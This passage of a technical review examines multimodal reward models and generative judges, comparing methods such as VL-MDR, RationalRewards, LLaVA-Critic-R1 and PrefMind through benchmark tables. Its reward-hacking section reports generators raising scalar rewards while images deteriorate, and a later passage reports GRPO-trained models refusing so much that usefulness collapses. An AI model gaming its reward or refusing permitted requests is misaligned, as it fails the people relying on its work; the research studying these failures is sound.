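The Molmo2 version has the highest average in the comparison, but it isn't the best on all six test sets, although the abstract suggests it is. R1-Reward is 9 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench, where it also beat BaseReward. GPT-5 leads by almost 25 points on MR²Bench-Image, but it also wrote some of the responses there and may favour its own. The Qwen3-VL version averages 6 points less than the Molmo2 version and slightly less than R1-Reward, so the design doesn't guarantee a strong judge.

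To test joint scoring itself, the researchers compared it with separate scoring on 73,000 training samples. Joint scoring raised the average from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2 and from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL comparison may be unequal, because five of the six joint scores are identical to those of the model trained on all 436,000 samples, which suggests that the table reuses that model. Even so, separate scoring did better on the three older image test sets.

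The VideoRewardBench row also suggests that written judgments can be wasted because a program can't read the verdict. R1-Reward scores 61.2% in this test, but the benchmark's developers measured 39.0%. LLaVA-Critic scores 14.7% here and 57.1% in the developers' test. Skywork-VL-Reward and the MM-RLHF reward model, which both output a number, differed by less than 3 points between the two tests. One test reports overall accuracy and the other macro accuracy, but that can't explain gaps of 20 to 40 points. It is more likely that the scoring program couldn't extract a verdict from some of the text.

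Joint scoring gives no reasons for its scores. *Learning What Matters* presents VL-MDR, a model that shows a little of what went into a score. From the question and image, VL-MDR selects three of 21 named dimensions, such as object counting or numeric calculation, and gives each a weight. It then scores the response on each dimension and adds up the weighted scores, all in a single pass. On VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR and UnifiedReward-Think both reached 71.8% macro accuracy, but VL-MDR took 0.218 GPU-hours, compared with 0.518 for UnifiedReward-Think.

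For the chart question, VL-MDR could show that Response 2 lost on numeric calculation, but not that it misread the Q2 bar. Providing the extra detail also required more work before training: three large multimodal models annotated about 414,000 pairs by dimension, of which 321,000 passed the filter. In an ablation on 200,000 pairs, the dimensions raised macro accuracy to 70.0%, from 60.9% for a plain scalar model. That baseline looks weak compared with the BaseReward study's scalar model, which reached 75.6% with a different set of 200,000 pairs.

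A developer can also use the trace only in training. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a small model learns to reproduce a reasoning teacher model's score distribution without writing a trace.

### Reasoning only when unsure

A judge can also reason only about the pairs that need it. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu and colleagues trained a text judge that gives a verdict with its first token, "A" or "B", and reasons only when its confidence is low. They used supervised training for the quick verdict, then GRPO to train the model to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. Because switching modes only adds that word, the model can start reasoning without processing the prompt again.

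The decision to switch depends on two measures. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.28 give a gap of 0.42, which is below the 8-billion-parameter model's threshold of 0.64, while 0.93 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.88, which is above it. The second measure is the average of −log p over the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B". A low value means that the model is giving noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. Each threshold is the measure's average on training pairs that the quick verdict got right.

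In the paper's formula, the judge reasons only when both measures are low, but judging by the results, it probably reasons when either one is low. Requiring both to be low would trigger reasoning less often than using either measure alone, and so save more tokens. On all three test sets, however, the combined rule saved fewer tokens than either measure alone.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy in percent, and the average time per pair on one A100 chip.

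| Test set | Quick verdict only | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure | Time, always reasons | Time, reasons when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 21.2 s | 11.9 s |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 25.1 s | 16.3 s |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 32.1 s | 29.0 s |

Selective reasoning kept the accuracy of full reasoning with 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less time on average. The savings were largest on RewardBench, the easiest set, and almost disappeared on JudgeBench, where the judge was rarely confident. A simpler rule that uses only the gap between "A" and "B" looks at least as good. It saved about 41% of the tokens on average, with accuracy 0.14 points lower than full reasoning.

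The judge skipped its reasoning on 5,687 of 14,632 pairs and got 214 of those wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214 errors. Across the three sets, reasoning corrected a wrong quick verdict on 1,803 pairs but made a right one wrong on 860.

Wu and colleagues calculate that always choosing the right mode would give 98.9%, 92.2% and 90.3% on the three sets, and they see better switching as the main opportunity. But these ceilings, like R1-Reward's "at least one of 15", can be high by chance. On JudgeBench, at least one of two unrelated judges with the same accuracies as the two modes would be right about 90% of the time. To get near the ceiling, the model would need some signal of which verdict to trust, and a high ceiling doesn't show that such a signal exists.

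A developer can build the same arrangement from two separate models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends having a scalar model filter the candidates and a generative judge decide the uncertain or important cases. For the eight responses above, a scalar model could rank all of them and a reasoning judge could compare the top two in both orders. At the multimodal timings, this would take about 5.5 seconds instead of 84. The reasoning judge cannot pick the best response if the scalar model ranks it below the top two.

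For text, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that starting with a cheap judge could match the best single language-model judge for 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost on seven sets of judging tasks, with only small gains in accuracy. The second judge has to be different enough to catch the first one's mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts with a cheap judge called JEV. It cites evidence that three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so it sends JEV's uncertain cases to a stronger reasoning judge.

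No multimodal reward model seems to switch its reasoning on and off this way yet. The closest work is *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a general multimodal model when to answer directly and when to reason first. Training can make such a model always reason or never reason, so the researchers balance the overall use of the two modes and reward whichever works better on each example. Across 11 multimodal tasks, the model reasoned less and still performed well.

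Perception errors would be the hard part for a multimodal judge. A judge that misreads the Q2 bar as 60 may give Response 2 a probability of 0.95 and never start to reason. When the judge is unsure because the bar is hard to read, a longer trace may not help, and examining a closer crop of the image might be a better use of the extra time.

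## Using critiques to improve the model being judged

The extra time a judge takes to write is worthwhile only if its judgments improve another model, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. In most training setups, the model being trained never sees the critique. It receives one number per response, just as it would from a scalar reward model. A few newer systems pass on the judge's text, for example as a rewritten prompt.

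To show that a critique's text helps the model being judged, a comparison has to use judges of equal accuracy, or use one judge with and without passing its text to the model. Few comparisons do either. A score alone can also be a useful training signal. Models trained with BaseReward, which outputs only a score, did better on most measures than models trained with R1-Reward, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

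### Scaling each update by the reward margin

The MM-RLHF project used its critique-then-score model to adjust direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. Let D be the rise in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the other response's. Training minimises

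loss = −log σ(β·D).

Ordinary DPO uses the same β for every pair. Zhang and colleagues set it from the reward margin δ, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's:

β(δ) = β₀(1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ))).

The default values are β₀ = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5. For the chart pair, with scores of 1.6 and −0.8, the margin is 2.4 and β is 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.70), or about 0.135. β stays below 0.15 however large the margin is. The margin is negative when the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the human label rejects. The formula could then give a negative β, so the researchers set a minimum of 0.1. A pair whose scores suggest it is mislabelled therefore still trains at the ordinary strength.

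At the start of training, D is zero and the chart pair gets 35% more weight in the model's updates than a pair with no margin. But a larger β makes the loss flatten sooner as D grows, so once D passes about 11, the chart pair gets less weight than it would with β at 0.1. Long answers can reach that point because D sums the changes over all their tokens.

After training on the MM-RLHF data with this method, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and its win rate on WildVision, a conversation test, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Much of this improvement may come from the 120,000 human-ranked pairs. The paper compares the scaling with ordinary DPO only in a chart, and describes the result as a steady improvement. It doesn't try margins from a scalar reward model, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contribute.

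A later comparison is less favourable to margin scaling. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models on the same preference pairs with several methods. Averaged over eight measures of answering, margin scaling scored lower than ordinary DPO with 2 billion parameters (56.6 against 60.4) and 4 billion (67.3 against 70.7), and slightly higher with 8 billion (73.6 against 73.4).

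One possible reason is that pairs with large margins tend to be easy. *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that multimodal DPO already overfits easy pairs and underfits hard ones. *Omni-DPO* (2025) warns that a model can get worse when trained aggressively on high-quality pairs it already fits well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could replace the human rankings. They had LLaVA-OneVision-7B answer each question eight times, ranked the answers with different reward models, and trained it on the resulting pairs. Better reward models helped slightly, but the human-annotated pairs worked far better. But the human-ranked answers came from stronger models, so the gap reflects the quality of the answers as well as the quality of the rankings. On hard multiple-choice questions, the small model sometimes got all eight answers wrong, so the reward model had no correct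 answer to pick.

### Inferring reasons from preference labels

RationalRewards, a judge of generated and edited images with 8 billion parameters, produces text that can serve both purposes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, designed it to critique one image at a time on up to four dimensions:

- how well the image follows the request
- how well an edit preserves the rest of the source image
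- physical and visual quality
- the accuracy of any written text in the image.

Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 4, with decimals allowed.

The training data consists of 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of images made from text, with labels but no explanations. The researchers treat the missing explanation as a hidden variable. Let x be the request and both images, y the label and z a rationale. The student model P should give the label a high probability, and a standard result gives a lower bound on it:

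log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x)).

Here q is a teacher that knows the label, and E averages over the rationales it writes. The first term is high when a rationale makes the label easy to predict. The second term, a measure of the distance between two distributions, is small when the student would write similar rationales without knowing the label. The training procedure approximates this in three steps:

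1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees the request, both images and the label, and writes a comparison with scores.
2. The teacher reads the comparison again without the label and names the image it favours. The researchers keep the comparison if this matches the label, as about 72% do.
3. The teacher critiques each image separately, using the comparison as a hint that it must not mention. The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learns from both kinds of text by supervised training, without seeing labels or hints.

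The filter in the second step can't check the comparison against the images, because its prompt contains only the request and the comparison. It can therefore miss hallucinations, although Wang and colleagues write that it rejects them. If the teacher invents a misspelled sign in the losing image, the comparison still favors the right image and passes the filter.

RationalRewards scored 64.2% on the image generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 70.3% on the editing part. The same student trained on the teacher's output without the label-guided rationales scored 57.4% and 65.6%. Both versions write text, so the difference comes from the labels and the filter rather than from writing.

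### Only the average reaches the generator

The image generator never receives the critiques, although Wang and colleagues describe them as detailed feedback for it on what to improve and why. By their formula, the reward in reinforcement learning is the plain average of the dimension scores, so an image with 3.5 for following the request and 2.5 for quality gets the same reward, 3.0, as one with the scores reversed.

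The researchers compared three sources of reward. MultiReward is a scalar reward from earlier work, and Qwen3-VL-32B is the untrained teacher acting as the judge. The table shows the average of the ten category scores on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images match their prompts.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
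| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

For most of the trained versions, the paper lists an overall score higher than the average of that version's category scores, by up to 4.8 points. Before training, the overall scores match the category averages. The three rewards rank in the same order by either measure.

RationalRewards clearly beats MultiReward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the judges also differ in their starting models and training data. The image-editing comparison with EditReward, a scalar reward model, has the same problem. On one editing test, training with RationalRewards raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 3.52 to 3.84, while EditReward raised it to 3.66. But RationalRewards also judges edits more accurately (70.3% against 67.2%). Neither comparison includes the needed control, a scalar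 reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on the same 80,000 pairs.

The comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B holds accuracy nearly constant, with the two judges scoring 64.2% and 64.1% on pairs of generated images, yet RationalRewards trained better generators. Wang and colleagues attribute this to steadier scores, since an untrained judge may give two similar images quite different scores. This suggests that accuracy on pairs doesn't capture everything important about a training reward. The comparison does not test whether writing critiques helps, because both judges can write them.

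### Evidence on reward hacking

Reward hacking means a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image with a scalar reward, the reward kept rising while the images visibly deteriorated. With RationalRewards, reward and image quality rose together. Much of this evidence consists of training curves and selected images, but benchmark scores support it. Training with MultiReward lowered the style scores of all three generators by 9 to 12 points, while RationalRewards left them about the same or slightly higher.

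The researchers explain the result by arguing that a judge can't easily inflate a score it has to justify. Their experiments don't test this, and their curves suggest other causes. MultiReward gave nearly the same score to all the images from a strong generator, and EditReward's scores varied so much that training became unstable. A better scalar model might have neither problem. The training prompts may also favour RationalRewards, because the researchers chose prompts whose first images it had scored below 3.0 on average.

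### Rewriting the prompt from a critique

At test time, the text does affect the generator. After each image, RationalRewards writes its critique and a revised request. If any dimension scores below 3.0, the generator tries once more with the revised request. In an invented example, a user asks for a bakery window with a sign reading "OPEN LATE", and the sign in the image reads "OPEN LAT". The critique gives text accuracy a 2.0, and the revised request asks for a sign that reads exactly "OPEN LATE" in large capitals, so the generator gets a specific correction that the score alone doesn't contain.

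The table compares this loop with reinforcement learning and with PromptEnhance, which rewrites the request before any image exists. PICA-Bench tests whether edits are physically realistic, for example in their shadows and reflections.

| Test | Generator | Unchanged | PromptEnhance | Training with RationalRewards | Critique loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.52 | – | 3.84 | 4.01 |
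| ImgEdit-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.27 | – | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| GEdit-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.51 | – | 7.37 | 7.23 |
| GEdit-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | – | 8.29 | 8.33 |
| PICA-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 41.07 | 45.28 | 44.25 | 48.12 |
| PICA-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.71 | 50.97 | 54.11 | 55.65 |

The loop beat training in five of the six rows. It also takes little compute to set up. The critique takes about 0.4 seconds per image, plus the time to generate a second image. Training is listed in the paper as 384 GPU-hours per generator in one place and 16 in another.

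It is unclear whether the loop's ImgEdit-Bench scores come from untrained generators. The abstract and figures present the loop as an alternative to training, but the discussion of results describes it as an addition to the trained models. If the loop was applied to the trained models, it added 0.17 points for FLUX.1 Kontext instead of 0.49.

The PICA-Bench results are the best evidence that a critique of the actual image helps, since PromptEnhance also rewrites the request but without access to that image. The loop beats PromptEnhance by 2.8 points with one generator and 4.7 with the other. However, the two methods use different models to rewrite the request, and only the loop gets a second attempt. A stricter test would run the same loop with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and, separately, generate two images from the original request and keep the one RationalRewards scores higher.

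### One model that judges and answers

Training a model to judge can also improve its own answers. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by GRPO on 40,000 preference pairs, with no cold start. They discarded the explanations GPT had written for these pairs so that the model had to find its own way to compare responses. The reward weights the verdict at 0.9 and the format at 0.1.

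The researchers tested the finished judge on ordinary questions and compared it with other models from the same starting point. One was instructed to reason before answering but had no further training. Another had the same GRPO training but was rewarded only for format. A third, ThinkLite-VL, was trained on 70,000 questions with known answers. The table gives average scores.

| Version | Perception | Image reasoning | Charts | Video | Judging |
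|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 73.3 | 46.3 | 61.3 |
| With instructions to reason first | 57.4 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 49.3 | 62.0 |
| Rewarded only for format | 57.4 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 68.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 60.2 | 46.9 | 75.2 | 51.5 | 57.2 |

The headline gain of 5.7% is relative and includes two judging tests. On the other 22 tests, the average rose from 53.4 to 56.4, almost matching ThinkLite-VL's 56.7. The version rewarded only for format reached 54.0, so most of the improvement came from learning to judge rather than from writing before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that deciding which response fits an image trains the model to look more carefully. They didn't train a version to output only verdicts, which would have shown whether the reasoning was necessary.

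Supervised training to copy GPT's verdicts and explanations on the same 40,000 pairs slightly lowered the model's average over all tests, from 54.3 to 53.6, while LLaVA-Critic-R1 reached 57.4. This isn't a fair test of critiques, because GPT's explanations come after the verdict instead of leading to it.

The researchers then had LLaVA-Critic-R1 write 128 answers to each question and choose among them in a knockout tournament. They did the same with LLaVA-Critic-R1+, which was trained to judge in the same way but started from ThinkLite-VL. The figures are averages over five reasoning and general tests.

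| Method | LLaVA-Critic-R1 | LLaVA-Critic-R1+ |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Most common of 128 answers | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Chosen by the starting model | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Chosen by the model itself | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| At least one of 128 right | 93.9 | 91.4 |

Self-critique added 9.1 points for one model and 6.4 for the other. These are relative gains of 16.5% and 11.1%, which average to the 13.8% in the abstract. It is fairer to compare self-critique with picking the most common answer, because both methods use all 128 answers. Self-critique leads that method by 5.7 and 3.9 points.

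The starting model chose from the same candidate answers, so the gaps of 4.6 and 3.2 points come from the difference in judge quality. They don't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, since both judges can reason before choosing. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each question requires 128 answers and 127 comparisons.

### Training a generator and a critic together

In PrefMind, the system that Zou and colleagues built, the answering model reads critiques during training and writes some itself. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Generator that will answer questions and a Critic. For each preference pair, they go through these steps:

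1. The Critic writes a critique of the two responses and picks one.
2. The Generator reads the critique but not the choice, writes a correction and makes its own choice.
3. The Critic reads the correction and decides again.
4. If both now agree with the human label, the Generator uses the discussion to write an improved version of the preferred response. The Critic compares the new response with the old one without knowing which is which, and its choice determines the Generator's reward.

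A choice earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 otherwise. The Critic gets an extra 0.5 for correcting its own mistake and loses an extra point for changing a correct choice to a wrong one. Pairs that fail the agreement test return later in training. After training, the Generator answers on its own.

The table shows each model's average score on the same eight measures of answering as before. All the models were trained on the same 39,369 pairs. The generative reward model writes out its judgments, but the model being trained receives only a reward.

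| Training method | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| GRPO | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| PPO | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Generative reward model | 56.2 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| PrefMind | 59.3 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| PrefMind, answering without the discussion | 58.7 | 73.0 | 74.7 |

PrefMind did best at the two larger sizes, though its Critic was a less accurate judge than a scalar reward model trained on the same data. The Critic judged 76.9% of pairs correctly at 4 billion parameters and 72.2% at 8 billion, compared with 79.8% and 77.7% for the scalar model. Greater judging accuracy therefore can't explain PrefMind's results. The Critic's written critiques are one possible cause, but PrefMind also differs from the other methods in how it rewards answers, in training the Generator to judge and in repeating failed pairs.

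The generative reward model shows no clear advantage when the trained model receives only its reward. Models trained this way scored below PPO at all three sizes and above GRPO at two. The generative reward model was also 6 to 8 points less accurate than the scalar model on preference pairs, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing critiques from the quality of the judge.

Written judgments also did not prevent reward hacking. On a safety test that scores safety and usefulness separately, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's safety from 43.7% to 70.7% but cut its usefulness from 92.2% to 24.0%, probably because the model refused too much. At 2 billion parameters, training with the generative reward model similarly raised safety from 43.1% to 73.7% and cut usefulness from 49.7% to 18.0%. PrefMind kept most or all of the usefulness at every size but improved safety less.

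The last row of the table comes closest to isolating the effect of the critiques. In that version, the Generator answers from the image and the question, without the discussion or the preferred response. It scored 0.6, 0.3 and 1.7 points lower than the full system but kept at least half of the gain over the untrained model at every size. Because the ablation removes both inputs, the small losses may come as much from the missing preferred response as from the missing critiques. A version that received the preferred response but not the discussion would separate the two effects.

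The discussion didn't make the Critic more accurate either. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the Critic's revised choices during training were correct less often than its first ones, because the Generator's corrections sometimes led it to change a correct choice to a wrong one.
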